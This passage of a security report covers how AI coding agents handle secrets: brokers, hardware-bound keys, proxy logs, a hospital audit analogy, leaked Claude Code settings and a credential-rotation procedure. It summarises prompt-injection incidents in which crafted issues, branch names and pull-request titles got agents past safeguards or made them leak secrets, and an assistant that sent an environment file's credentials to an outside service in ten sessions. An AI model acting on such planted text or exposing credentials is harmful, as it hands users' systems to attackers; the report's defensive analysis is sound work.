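*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes how this works for cloud systems. The broker checks that someone has approved a particular change, then creates an identity that can make only that change. On AWS, for example, it can restrict a session to one operation on one firewall group. If the approval has been withdrawn, the broker does not create the identity. The identity's tokens last 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, and 15 minutes on AWS, the shortest period AWS supports.

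A 60-second token copied at a random moment remains valid for 30 seconds on average. A copy found later in a log is harmless because it has expired, but 30 seconds is long enough for an agent to do damage, since the PocketOS deletion took nine. The token's narrow scope therefore matters more for protecting against an agent's own mistakes, and its short life mainly limits theft.

Other designs make stolen copies useless immediately. *AI Identity* (2026) describes proof-of-possession tokens, which work only with a private key that the legitimate agent keeps. Each request needs a new signature made with that key, covering the request's method, address and time, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a broker also issues a new, narrower token each time one agent hands work to another, and only the receiving agent can use it.

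Every broker has to recognise the agent before it issues anything, and using a permanent password for this would recreate the original problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a credential that proves which program is asking and gives no other access. The broker grants authority to act separately, only after it has examined the user, the policy and the requested action.

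Some brokers perform the action themselves. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) argue in *CapSeal* that a general-purpose proxy still lets an agent reshape requests in harmful ways. Their broker limits the method, host, path and form of each request, and removes credentials from the replies. This is more precise than approving a host, but someone has to describe every permitted request in advance, and deny rules for files have the same difficulty.

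### Keys that cannot leave the hardware

*Agent Authenticator*, a November 2026 paper by the independent researcher Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, describes a design that goes further than placeholders by removing the reusable secret. Ganesan studied five incidents from 2025 and 2026 and identified four failure classes. The table compares how placeholders and Ganesan's design handle each class.

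| Failure class | What goes wrong | Placeholders, as in Claude Code | Agent Authenticator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient bearer secrets | Any program on the machine can read a credential and use it anywhere | Hide it from sandboxed commands; other programs can still read it | Keeps keys in hardware that does not release them |
| In-agent controls | Safeguards run inside the agent, so whatever subverts the agent can disable them | Put the proxy outside the sandbox | Puts the checks in a separate service |
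| Over-broad scope | A credential allows more than the task needs, for too long | No change | Limits services, actions and time |
| Missing attribution | A service cannot distinguish the agent from its user | No change | Gives each agent its own key and ties it to a named person |

Ganesan's design is modeled on the passkey, a login key that a phone or computer stores in secure hardware and uses only for the website it belongs to. A person must approve every passkey login, so an agent working alone cannot use passkeys. The design gives the agent a similar key for each service, held by the authenticator, a program that runs separately from the agent.

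The key comes with a mandate, a statement that a person signs with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the key covers, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. When the agent tries to act, the harness gives the authenticator the identity of the service it is actually connected to. The model cannot change this information, so a hostile web page cannot trick it into logging in to the wrong service. The authenticator checks the action against the mandate and signs the request. If a high-risk action needs fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone before signing, and the approval covers only that action. The service checks the signature and issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

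Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements. The evaluation consists of judging what would have happened in the five incidents:

- A malicious issue on GitHub led an agent to publish the contents of private repositories. Ganesan judges this *contained*, because the mandate would name the permitted repositories.
- Crafted branch names and settings files got past coding agents' safeguards. Ganesan also judges this contained, because the checks would run outside the agent.
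- A crafted pull-request title made several agents leak a repository's secrets. The design would have *blocked* this, because the agents' environment would hold no secrets.
- Malicious versions of Nx, a build tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The design would have blocked this too, because there would be no credentials on disk to collect.
- The Shai-Hulud worm used stolen tokens to publish itself in its victims' software packages. It would have failed because the keys do not work on other machines and each publication needs a person's approval.

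These judgments are plausible but weak evidence. Ganesan chose incidents that illustrate the failure classes and then designed a system to address them, so a good match was likely. Blocking the worm also depends partly on people refusing bad requests, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Ganesan acknowledges that approval fatigue needs study. Most desktop operating systems also cannot prove which program asked for a signature, so malware on the same computer might pose as the agent.

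Adoption may be the largest obstacle, because services must accept the new logins. For services that do not, the authenticator would fetch an ordinary token and keep it from the model, much as the proxies do now.

### What the proxy's log can prove

A log of file reads shows that a program opened a file, but not whether anyone used the secret inside, because whoever has read a key can use it later from another computer. A proxy that inserts the credential can record the time, host, requested operation and server response for every use.

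The proxy's log can also show that the agent's commands did not use the real token, provided that the commands never held the token, the log is complete, and it contains no requests with that token. No log of file reads can show this. The conclusion fails if the agent could get the token another way, such as through the built-in Read tool or a command outside the sandbox.

The log should not store a copy of the secret. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing login headers and keeping the connection's name, the policy decision and an identifier that links related entries. Another method is to use digests, which are short fingerprints computed from the submitted data. *CredLeakBench* (2026), a test of credential leaks, decides whether an agent leaked a secret by comparing digests with entries in a network log that programs can add to but not change. It ignores the agent's own account. A digest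 matches only an exact copy, so this method misses a secret that the agent has rewritten or split up.

An attacker might also alter the log. Jin and colleagues chain the entries together so that later changes can be detected. Ganesan's authenticator does the same, and it also records refused requests. It includes the latest link of the chain in every login, so each service holds independent evidence of what the log contained when the login occurred.

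Anthropic directs companies that want such a log of traffic from Claude Code's sandbox to run their own proxy in place of the built-in one. Claude Code then stops applying its lists of allowed domains to that traffic, and the company would probably have to do the masking itself. A company can instead keep the built-in proxy and send its traffic on through a corporate one. The corporate proxy would record the hosts but not the contents of encrypted requests, so its log could show a connection to GitHub but not which credential the request carried or what the request did. With either kind of log, finding out why the agent made a request requires matching the request to the agent's own records.

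### What placeholders do not protect

An agent can misuse a secret without reading it. If the user approves a host for a masked token, the agent can ask that host for anything the token permits, including deletions. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgment to score eight threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact on five-point scales. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12 and no further, because an attacker who controls the agent can still use the connection without stealing the key.

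The break-even rule can include masking. In the moderate example, when 1 read in 2,500 leads to harm, refusing and logging each cost about 2 dollars per read. Suppose a mask costs 1 cent per read to set up and prevents 80% of the loss. Masking then costs about 81 cents per read. If it prevents only half the loss, because most of the harm comes from misuse on approved hosts, it costs about the same as logging. A company should therefore mask the tokens that thieves could use elsewhere and narrow the permissions of those that an agent could misuse directly.

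Most database drivers and plain SSH ignore the settings that direct traffic to the proxy, so inside Claude Code's sandbox they cannot connect even to an allowed host. Anthropic's remedy is to run these commands outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access and the real credentials. Masking a database password therefore hides it only from commands that don't need it.

Git over SSH fails in the Mac sandbox. On Linux it works, but the sandbox may block the SSH agent, a program that signs logins on the user's behalf. If it does, Git must read the key file itself, which masking is meant to prevent. Docker forwards the user's SSH agent into its sandbox, so commands can request signatures but cannot copy the key. Jin and colleagues object that this still gives the AI agent a powerful connection whose misuse is hard to limit. Their broker runs approved SSH commands itself and checks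 that it has reached the right server.

Users must also list every secret, and a mask can cover only a single file, not a folder. A sample configuration from the programming site Arrange Act Assert uses nine entries to hide the credentials of five services. Such a list would still miss a stray token like the one at PocketOS. Removing credentials from the agent's environment avoids the problem. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a system for healthcare in which each agent has a companion program that holds all the keys and adds them to requests. An earlier audit had found credentials in startup scripts, settings files and environment files. After the change, the agent's container held none.

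Placeholders can't protect private documents that an agent needs to read. A command can log in to GitHub with a placeholder because only GitHub needs the real token, but an agent summarising a contract or a patient's notes needs the text itself. Controls on outgoing traffic help, but data can still leak through approved hosts. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic missed a way for attackers to steal data by uploading files through Anthropic's own API. The owner of such documents must still decide whether to refuse a read or to allow and log it.

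## Hospital records: open access with review afterwards

Hospitals had to decide who may read patients' notes long before AI agents existed. Many let staff open far more records than their work requires, and rely on logging each access and reviewing the logs afterwards.

### Why hospitals rarely refuse

Refusing a doctor access to a record can injure a patient, because the doctor may miss an allergy or a drug the patient already takes. Hospitals also struggle to predict who will need which record. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, argues that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules and that access to information takes precedence over privacy in a crisis.

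Most hospital systems grant access by role, so a ward nurse can open the records of that ward's patients. Such rules go out of date quickly. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, note that trainee doctors and medical students change departments as often as once a week. Hospitals therefore tend to define roles broadly, but some staff still lack access they need. In a 2008 study, Andresen and Aasland surveyed 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers. They found that missing access had stopped 26.5% of them from doing a task, and that 17.6% admitted having read a patient's record at least once without a professional reason.

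Hospitals deal with the remaining refusals through "break-the-glass" access, which lets staff override the normal limits in an emergency. According to *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*, the name comes from breaking the glass to pull a fire alarm. Suppose an unconscious patient arrives and the doctor on duty has no right to open the record. The system warns the doctor that the record is outside their normal access and requires a reason, often picked from a menu. Some systems also ask for a password again or limit how long the record stays open. The record then opens at once, and the system logs the doctor's name, the patient, the time and the reason. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the three usual conditions as a mandatory justification, automatic logging and a review afterwards.

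Unlike a permission prompt in a coding agent, break-the-glass doesn't require anyone else to approve the access. The person who wants the record answers the prompt and is accountable for the answer.

In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges* describes an industry profile for these audit trails, which should show which records a given user opened, which users opened a given record, and which logins failed. Region Stockholm's *Gemensam rutin för åtkomstkontroll* (2025) requires both automatic logging and systematic, recurring checks.

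Patients in Norway can also look up who has read their health information, according to Helsenorge's *What does ‘sharing health information’ mean?*. A patient may notice something that a compliance officer would not, such as the name of a former spouse who works at the hospital.

### The case for trusting first and checking later

*Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) makes a general argument for this approach. Security systems limit the risks of granting access but rarely account for the risks of refusing it. Povey's example is an employee with a deadline who arrives early, finds the printer's settings broken and cannot reach an administrator. The rules forbid the employee to change the settings, although a sensible administrator would allow it.

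Povey calls such actions questionable, to distinguish them from actions that the rules plainly allow and actions that are plainly dangerous. A conventional system refuses questionable actions, while an optimistic one permits and logs them so that an administrator can later accept them, undo them or withdraw the privilege. Povey suggests that the optimistic approach may work better than strict control in health care, but that the risk of fraud is too great in accounting.

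The argument assumes that people generally behave well, that they seldom need to take questionable actions, and that an administrator can repair the damage. To make repair possible, Povey's prototype, `tudo`, saved enough information to reverse a user's changes to files. It also stopped a session when its log storage was nearly full, so that nobody could fill the disk to avoid being logged.

The third assumption fails for reads, because nobody can undo them. Povey adapted a model by Clark and Wilson, who held that commercial systems mainly need to keep data correct, while military systems mainly need to keep it secret. Medical records must be both correct and secret. Povey's design would let a hospital reverse a wrong entry in a patient's notes, but it offers no remedy when a curious employee reads them.

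Punishment may deter such employees, and the computer scientist Butler Lampson gives it a central role. Lampson (2013), in *Retroactive Security*, calls access control a failure and proposes dealing with breaches after they happen. Fear of jail, for example, keeps burglars out of houses. Microsoft's *Retroactive security (slides)*, a summary of the talk, says the basic problem with access control is that "its job is to say 'No'". Reviewing what happened also removes the need to anticipate every possible event.

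Lampson (2005), in *Accountability and Freedom*, describes real-world security as a combination of good enough locks and painful enough penalties, and adds that this combination fails on the internet because nobody can find the culprits. It suits hospitals better because they lock outsiders out, and each insider logs in under a known name and could be fired for misusing access.

### When the exception becomes routine

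Povey's second assumption, that questionable actions are infrequent, did not hold in Norwegian hospitals. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system with extensive exception routes. Staff used these routes so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions.

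*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study of access control in Norway in which about 12,300 staff, or 45% of users, had authorised themselves to open records. They had done so for about half of 100,000 patients' records. The share of accesses may be much smaller, since staff can open one record many times by the ordinary route. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, a 2008 project found that staff used the exception route for about 15% of all documents opened. A third of the route's most frequent users did not deliberately choose the reason they gave.

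Frequent exceptions make review much harder. Checking just one access for each of those 50,000 records, at two minutes each, would take almost 1,700 hours. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was huge and many of the reasons given were uninformative or came from a menu. In a master's thesis, Magnussen and Stavik simulated the review of exception logs at a large hospital. They found that a complete audit was infeasible and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job.

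The logs were still useful for improving the rules. Where staff had given an informative reason, Rostad and Edsberg could see which needs the ordinary rules had not met. Magnussen and Stavik recommend tying access to decisions about a patient's treatment, so that a referral, for example, gives the receiving specialist access to the record. Fewer people would then need the exception route, and reviewers could examine a larger share of its uses.

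### Finding 100 misuses in a million reads

Hospitals can also use software to flag suspicious accesses, but misuse is rare enough that most alerts will be false. Suppose staff read records a million times and 100 of those reads are misuse. A detector that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate reads would produce 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 would be real.

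At five minutes per alert, reviewers would need about 840 hours. At 60 dollars an hour, that is about 5 cents per read, five times the cost of logging and review assumed in the earlier break-even examples. Even so, reviewers would expect to find 90 misuses by checking the alerts, compared with one if they did roughly the same work on 10,000 randomly chosen reads.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few misuses. A detector that caught all 100 misuses would still mix them with 9,999 false alerts. In the table, the detection rate stays at 90% and only the false-alarm rate changes.

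| Legitimate reads wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Fabbri and LeFevre report that the University of Michigan Health System collected over 4 million log records in one week. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 40,000 false alarms a week, enough to occupy 84 full-time reviewers.

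### Setting aside reads with an ordinary reason

Fabbri and LeFevre instead identified the accesses that need no review. Michigan's log recorded the time, user, patient and action, but not why the user opened the record. They observed that the reason is usually elsewhere in the hospital's database. For example, if Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, that explains why he opened her record.

They call a general pattern of this kind an explanation template. It is a database query that must trace a path from the patient in a log entry, through other tables, to the user in the same entry. A longer path might run from Alice to an appointment with Dr. Mike, then to his department, and then to Dr. Dave, who also works there. An appointment with an unrelated doctor would not explain Dr. Dave's access, because the path would never reach him.

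An algorithm searches the database for paths that explain many accesses and suggests them as templates for an administrator to review, so nobody has to write all the templates by hand. The researchers also inferred which staff work together, since the database did not record relationships such as which nurse assists which doctor. In a test on more than 4.5 million accesses, the method explained over 94%.

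*Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and Lefevre, 2013) added patients' diagnoses as a source of reasons for accesses. The method later became a commercial product, and Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) lists filtering out 95–99% of accesses as the product's selling point.

Filtering out reads that have an ordinary explanation makes misuse considerably easier to detect. If 94% of the million reads have such an explanation, 60,000 remain. If those include all 100 misuses, 1 remaining read in 600 is misuse, compared with 1 in 10,000 before. The same detector would then produce 90 true alerts and about 600 false ones, so 13% of alerts would be real. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because the reads that a detector wrongly flags tend to be unusual, and those are also the reads that the filter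 leaves behind.

An explanation can also clear an improper access. If a children's doctor looks up a neighbour's child out of curiosity, and a colleague in the same department is treating the child, the department template explains the access. Another of Fabbri and LeFevre's templates explains an access by the user's earlier access to the same record, which would clear every access by a snooper after the first. The 94% figure therefore measures how much reviewing the filter saves, not whether those accesses were proper.

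### Whether penalties work

Fabbri and LeFevre mention that in 2008 the US State Department fired employees for inappropriately accessing Barack Obama's passport file. The employees had access to personal records for their jobs and used it out of curiosity, which is also a problem in hospitals. In the same year, hospital employees improperly opened Britney Spears's medical record.

Both cases involve famous people, whose records organisations often watch. According to Fabbri and LeFevre, the other common trigger for a review was a complaint. An ordinary patient who suspected nothing would not complain and so had little protection, and staff who knew this had less reason to fear discovery.

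Once a hospital detects snooping, a mild response may be enough to stop it from recurring. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, a nonrandomised trial from 2022, found that an email warning after a first unauthorised access was 95% effective in preventing another. Staff who received no warning repeatedly accessed records without authorisation. The result may not apply at other hospitals, and it covers only staff the hospital had already caught.

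ASTM, a standards organisation, describes access logs as supporting documents for disciplinary and legal action. In a hospital, then, reviewing the logs mainly discourages future improper access, and prevents little of the harm from the access under review.

### Applying the hospital argument to agents

The strongest reason for open access in hospitals is that refusing a file can endanger a patient, but this reason doesn't apply to most AI agents. Refusing a file to a coding agent usually delays a developer by a few minutes. A company that copies the hospital model for such an agent accepts weak review without the medical reason that justifies it. The argument for open access is stronger where delay is dangerous, such as when an agent helps a doctor in an emergency or traces the cause of an outage in a hospital's systems.

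Deterrence transfers poorly from hospital staff to AI agents, because an agent has no job to lose and a warning given in one session has no effect on the next unless the harness includes it again. Warnings can still work as instructions, as they did in Wang and colleagues' tests. A company can also add a deny rule that applies to every session at once, but a hospital can't change its staff's habits that way. However, a bad habit in a model appears in every session that uses it, whereas one nurse's snooping is limited to that nurse.

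Auditing can deter the people who run agents if the log connects each agent to a named user. It does not deter prompt injection, because the attacker is an outsider whose name never enters the log. Lampson's objection about the internet then applies, since there is nobody to punish. Povey's assumption of trustworthy users also fails, because an honest user's agent may follow a stranger's instructions.

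Questioning an agent is little use, as the PocketOS case showed. Fabbri and LeFevre had to infer a doctor's purpose from appointments, but a harness can record the user's request and every tool call before the read, so a company could build explanation templates for agents. A read might count as explained if the user named the file, if the project's code loads it, or if the file is in the same folder as one the user asked the agent to change. An SSH key opened during work on a web page's colours would remain unexplained. The templates should ignore any text the agent found while working, since an attacker could otherwise plant an explanation in a web page.

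Agents' speed increases the volume of reads. If 500 developers each run agents that open 400 files a day, the company reaches a million reads in five working days, and the 840 hours of review recur every week. Reviewing whole sessions would reduce the work. At 40 reads per session, the million reads become 25,000 sessions, and a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of sessions would produce about 250 false alerts. This works only if the detector judges each session as a whole, because checking each read separately, with independent errors of 1%, would flag about a third of harmless sessions.

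Povey's argument fits agents better than hospitals in one respect, because a company can replace a password that an agent has read, which is the kind of repair the third assumption requires. But agents act so quickly that the company may have only seconds to do it.

Coding agents already have something like break-the-glass access. When the sandbox blocks a command, an agent in Cursor or Codex can ask to run it outside. Based on the Norwegian logs, two precautions seem sensible. First, reviewers should give little weight to the stated reason and compare it with what the user asked for. Hospital staff picked reasons from a menu without much thought, but an agent can easily write a convincing one every time. Second, the company should count how often agents use this route. If they run a tenth of their commands outside the sandbox, and most of those commands need the same package folder, the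 company should allow that folder in the ordinary rules so that reviewers only have to check the few unusual requests.

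## Leaked Claude Code settings: where secrets go after a read, and how to respond

A company can replace a leaked password only if it knows about the leak, and the copy may be in a file that nobody expects to contain passwords. In November 2026 Apiiro, an application security company, reported passwords and keys in more than 1,000 public GitHub projects, all in a settings file that Claude Code uses.

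### How an approval saves a password

When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic, the first such answer creates a file called `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder, where Claude Code stores the approval as a rule. Some rules are patterns that cover many commands, and others contain the exact text of one command. These two invented rules show the difference:

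```
Bash(npm test:*)
Bash(PGPASSWORD=example-password psql billing)
```

The first allows any command that begins with `npm test`. The second allows a single database login and stores the password in plain text.

An agent may read a password from an environment file, copy it into a login command and ask to run it. If a user who is tired of prompts permanently approves the command, Claude Code saves it in a rule, password included. A password that the user pasted into the conversation can end up in a rule the same way. iTnews reports that Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two of Anthropic's models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and traced it to Claude Code rather than the model, so switching models doesn't help.

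### What Apiiro found

Apiiro searched public GitHub for the settings file and found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories. About 1 copy in 93 (1,122 files) contained at least one secret, for a total of 1,379 different secrets. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. Others included 43 SSH logins for public servers and 23 AWS keys. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but some belonged to 63 organisations. One file held the owner password for the cloud database of a medical-records app.

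Apiiro then extended its search to older versions of the file, saved agent transcripts, and the settings file that teams share on purpose. This raised the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. A search of only the current local settings files would have missed 1,160 of those secrets, nearly half.

Apiiro classified the credentials by format and context, as Menow's *Claude Code* explains, and did not test any of them. One organisation confirmed that its key had been live. The totals count exposures, and nobody knows how many of the secrets still worked or how many an attacker used.

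Secret scanners, the usual defence, did poorly on these files. Gitleaks flagged 564 of the 1,122 (50%) and TruffleHog flagged 643 (57%). Running both would have caught 81% and missed 215 files. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports Apiiro's explanation that scanners look for known key formats, such as a provider's prefix or a long random string, but a password typed after `PGPASSWORD=` can be an ordinary word.

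Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News that Claude Code had not removed secrets from what it saves. He said Anthropic was looking into prevention, including basic secret scanning and making auto mode catch such commands. Cherny recommended auto mode over permission rules, but agreed with a reader that the same exposure could happen in auto mode.

Cherny also argued that people must have created and committed the exposed copies by hand, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when it creates it. That is only part of the explanation. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* points out that Claude Code adds the exclusion to the developer's personal Git configuration, which stays on one laptop, so a colleague who copies the project doesn't get it. Claude had also co-authored the commit that changed the file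 in 539 of the 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets, though perhaps because a user asked it to commit everything.

Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025, and in April 2026 the security firm Lakera found the same file in packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), 428 of about 46,500 packages contained the file, and 33 of those copies (1 in 13) held credentials. That share is much higher than on GitHub, but the two searches may have defined a secret differently.

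### Ten reads of one environment file

A secret can also leave a company repeatedly without anyone publishing it. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case from NordLayer, a security company, in which a quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed code changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an environment file for a GitLab access token, which also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

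In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. Once, when a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, it printed all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more credentials. It then told the user that it had leaked secrets and advised rotating them.

NordLayer sells the monitoring product that observed these sessions, and the published account names neither the company nor the assistant. Still, the account is unsurprising, since it involves no attacker and the project's own instructions called for the read. A deny rule would have stopped the engineer's work. Someone could have spotted the pattern after the first session, but only by reviewing a log.

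Rotating the passwords after that session would not have solved the problem either, because the new passwords would have gone into the same file and the next session would have sent them out again. Moving the GitLab token to its own file, or giving the assistant a placeholder, would have kept the other credentials out of the model's context.

### The copies a read can create

| Copy | How the secret gets there | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
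|---|---|---|---|
| Model's context | The harness adds the file's contents to the conversation | The model, which can repeat it in later tool calls | Until the session ends or the harness condenses the history |
| Provider's servers | The harness sends the conversation with each request | The provider | 30 days as standard for Anthropic's commercial customers |
| Transcript | Claude Code writes each tool result to the user's disk | Any program running as the user | 30 days by default |
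| Memory file or handoff note | The agent writes the value down for a later session | Later agents and anyone who shares the folder | Until someone deletes it |
| Saved rule | The user permanently approves a command that contains the value | Any program running as the user | Until someone deletes the rule |
| Git history | A person or agent commits one of these files | Everyone who has the repository | Indefinitely, in every copy |

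An ordinary read in Claude Code creates the first three copies, and the others depend on what the agent or user does next. The provider may also receive more than the agent needed. Sonar's *your secrets are leaking to ai coding agents* describes a researcher who found that Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, uploaded entire repositories to cloud storage. A fake key and a fake database password from an environment file appeared unaltered in the traffic.

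Copies of secrets build up unnoticed on the user's disk. Rentier Digital reports that one developer who searched a home directory found 600 secrets in plain text among Claude Code's files. Apiiro also found many secrets in agents' memory files and in handoff and deployment notes that developers had committed to GitHub.

The copy in Git history is the hardest to remove. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* reports that Hush Security examined 7,681 agent configuration files that held credentials and found 243 in which a secret was gone from the current version but still present in an earlier one. The researchers looked back only seven revisions, so the true number is probably higher.

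Attackers' tools routinely search this commit history. The security company GitGuardian hid nine credentials in a simulated repository and gave it to ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out break-in tests. The agent found eight of them in every run in which it investigated, including a key that a developer had removed in the next commit. These results come from *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a Help Net Security article that GitGuardian sponsored.

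### How quickly attackers use a leaked secret

In November 2026, Microsoft described an attack in which an AI agent searched GitHub for leaked secrets, found one that belonged to an application and logged in with it. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was copying data from the victim's Azure Key Vault, a service that stores keys and passwords. Some requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but the agent succeeded with the right one about 28 seconds later.

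Help Net Security links this attack to ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed it only to agent software in general. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) adds that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. The time is counted from the start of the search, when the secret may already have been public for years.

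Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University measured the time from publication instead. They put decoy keys into 300 Docker images, which are packaged programs, and published them for anyone to download, without advertising. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports the results for the first 100 images. Bots used the AWS keys after a median of 51 seconds, and used 93% of them within five minutes.

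An hourly review would have about a 1.4% chance of falling within those 51 seconds. Even a program that cancelled every key one minute after publication would have been too late for more than half of them. The only dependable protection against leaks through a public registry is to stop keys from being published there.

However, rotating a key can still prevent losses after someone has first used it. Almost every bot began by checking with AWS whether the key worked, and about half of the internet addresses stopped there. The decoy OpenAI keys had a few small bursts of use and then several quiet weeks. About a month after the last image went up, someone sent 143 requests with one key in less than a day and emptied the account. Cancelling the key during the quiet weeks would have saved the balance. The researchers suspect that thieves resell tested keys. Nobody spent money through the AI keys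 that had restricted permissions.

Thieves also look for the files that coding agents leave behind. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the pseudonymous security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes decoy servers that offered fake environment files. Over six days, six machines stole 53 fake AWS credentials and tried them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. The files they requested included configuration files for Claude Code and Cursor.

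Many owners leave leaked credentials active for years. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) tested credentials found in 224 million public repositories, and 543,699 still worked. The median working credential had been public for 784 days. That median doesn't show how long leaked credentials usually stay active, because it excludes those that owners had already revoked.

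Leaving a stolen credential in place can also allow a second attack. GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories in 2026 after an attacker allegedly broke in with credentials that were stolen a month earlier and never replaced, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*.

### Whether every read calls for rotation

None of these measurements starts with an authorised agent reading a file. After such a read, the secret is on the provider's servers and in a transcript on the user's disk, but possibly no stranger has seen it. Deciding whether to replace it is harder than deciding what to do about a key that has been made public.

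The case for rotating a secret after every read is that nobody can be sure where it went. A log may miss a script that copied it, and a thief who logs in with a valid password looks like the owner. Rotation makes every copy useless, including the ones nobody found. Rotating every time also means the decision isn't left to people who would rather believe that nothing happened.

The main argument against rotating credentials after every read is cost. Some agents read environment files in almost every session, and replacing a credential can break any program that still uses the old one. NordLayer's file held at least five credentials. If each replacement took 50 dollars of a developer's time, rotating them after all ten sessions would have cost at least 2,500 dollars, and the next session would have exposed the new ones. Teams that constantly rotate credentials after harmless reads may also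 respond more slowly when one becomes public.

Rotating a credential is worthwhile when the chance that the copies lead to misuse, multiplied by the loss that rotation could still prevent, exceeds the cost of replacing it. At 50 dollars per replacement and a loss of 10,000 dollars, as in the moderate example used earlier, the chance must exceed 1 in 200. In the severe example, with a loss of 1 million dollars, the threshold is 1 in 20,000. If a program could replace the password for 10 cents, the threshold in the moderate example would drop to 1 in 100,000, and rotating after every read might make sense.

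Until secrets are that easy to replace, a read by an authorised agent should not by itself trigger rotation if the task needed the secret and the record shows that the secret went no further than the provider and the transcript. Rotation is the better choice if the record has gaps or the agent opened a powerful credential unrelated to its task. It is also the better choice if the agent read web pages or other outside text in that session and could send data out, because a hidden instruction may have made it pass the secret on. This decision mostly does not arise for short-lived tokens because they expire first.

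### Responding to an exposure

1. **Identify the secrets.** List every credential in the file, not only the one the agent needed. For each, find out who owns it, whether it still works and what it opens. If the file has changed since the read, check the version the agent saw.

2. **Work out who could have seen them.** Go through the possible copies and check whether any of them reached a public repository, a package or a shared folder. Microsoft and GitGuardian advise treating any secret in a public repository as compromised, without waiting for signs of abuse, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

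3. **Decide which to replace, and in what order.** Start with working credentials that are public and open production systems or other credentials. If a credential stays in use after an agent has read it, write down why, so that an investigator can later distinguish a decision from an oversight.

4. **Rotate.** Find the programs that depend on the credential, give them a new one, and cancel the old one. The exposure ends only with the cancellation. If a powerful key is already public, cancel it first and accept the outage, because tracing every dependent program can take longer than an attack. NHI Management Group, which trains companies to manage credentials for software, also recommends cancelling any tokens or sessions that someone obtained with the old credential.

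5. **Check how anyone used the old credential.** Examine the service's records from the first read or publication until the cancellation. Stolen credentials produce normal logins, so look for what an intruder would leave behind, such as new keys, new accounts and new permissions. Another sign is a single source logging in as several applications. Keep recording refused logins after the cancellation too, since an unexplained attempt with the old key suggests that a stranger has a copy.

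6. **Clean up the copies.** Search for the exact value, because scanners that rely on formats miss many passwords. Willison (2026) published a tool that looks for a known secret and its common encodings. Pass the secret to it through a variable rather than typing it, or the search will create another copy. Delete the saved rules, notes and transcripts that contain it, and leave the value out of the incident log.

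Apiiro advises that, before cleaning up, companies rotate every credential the settings file has ever held, because deleting the file leaves the secrets in Git history and in other people's copies of the repository. A company that deletes the file first may believe it has finished while the old credentials still work.

Cleanup also has to come before some preventive measures. GitLab can reject attempts to add the settings file to a repository, but its rule checks only new files, so changes to an existing copy still go through. A rule set for a group of projects also doesn't apply to projects created before the rule.

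Apiiro also advises approving patterns instead of exact commands and referring to secrets through environment variables. Patterns keep the secret out of the file but also allow commands the user hasn't reviewed. A rule that allows every `psql` command, for example, would let the agent delete tables without asking. Variables avoid this problem because a rule for an exact command containing `$DB_PASSWORD` stores only the variable's name and still covers just that command.

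## Microsoft 365 Copilot's missing log entries: what an audit trail must record

A company needs a complete log to find out who saw a leaked secret, but it can rely on an incomplete one for months without noticing. This happened to customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that opens and summarises files for users of Microsoft's office software.

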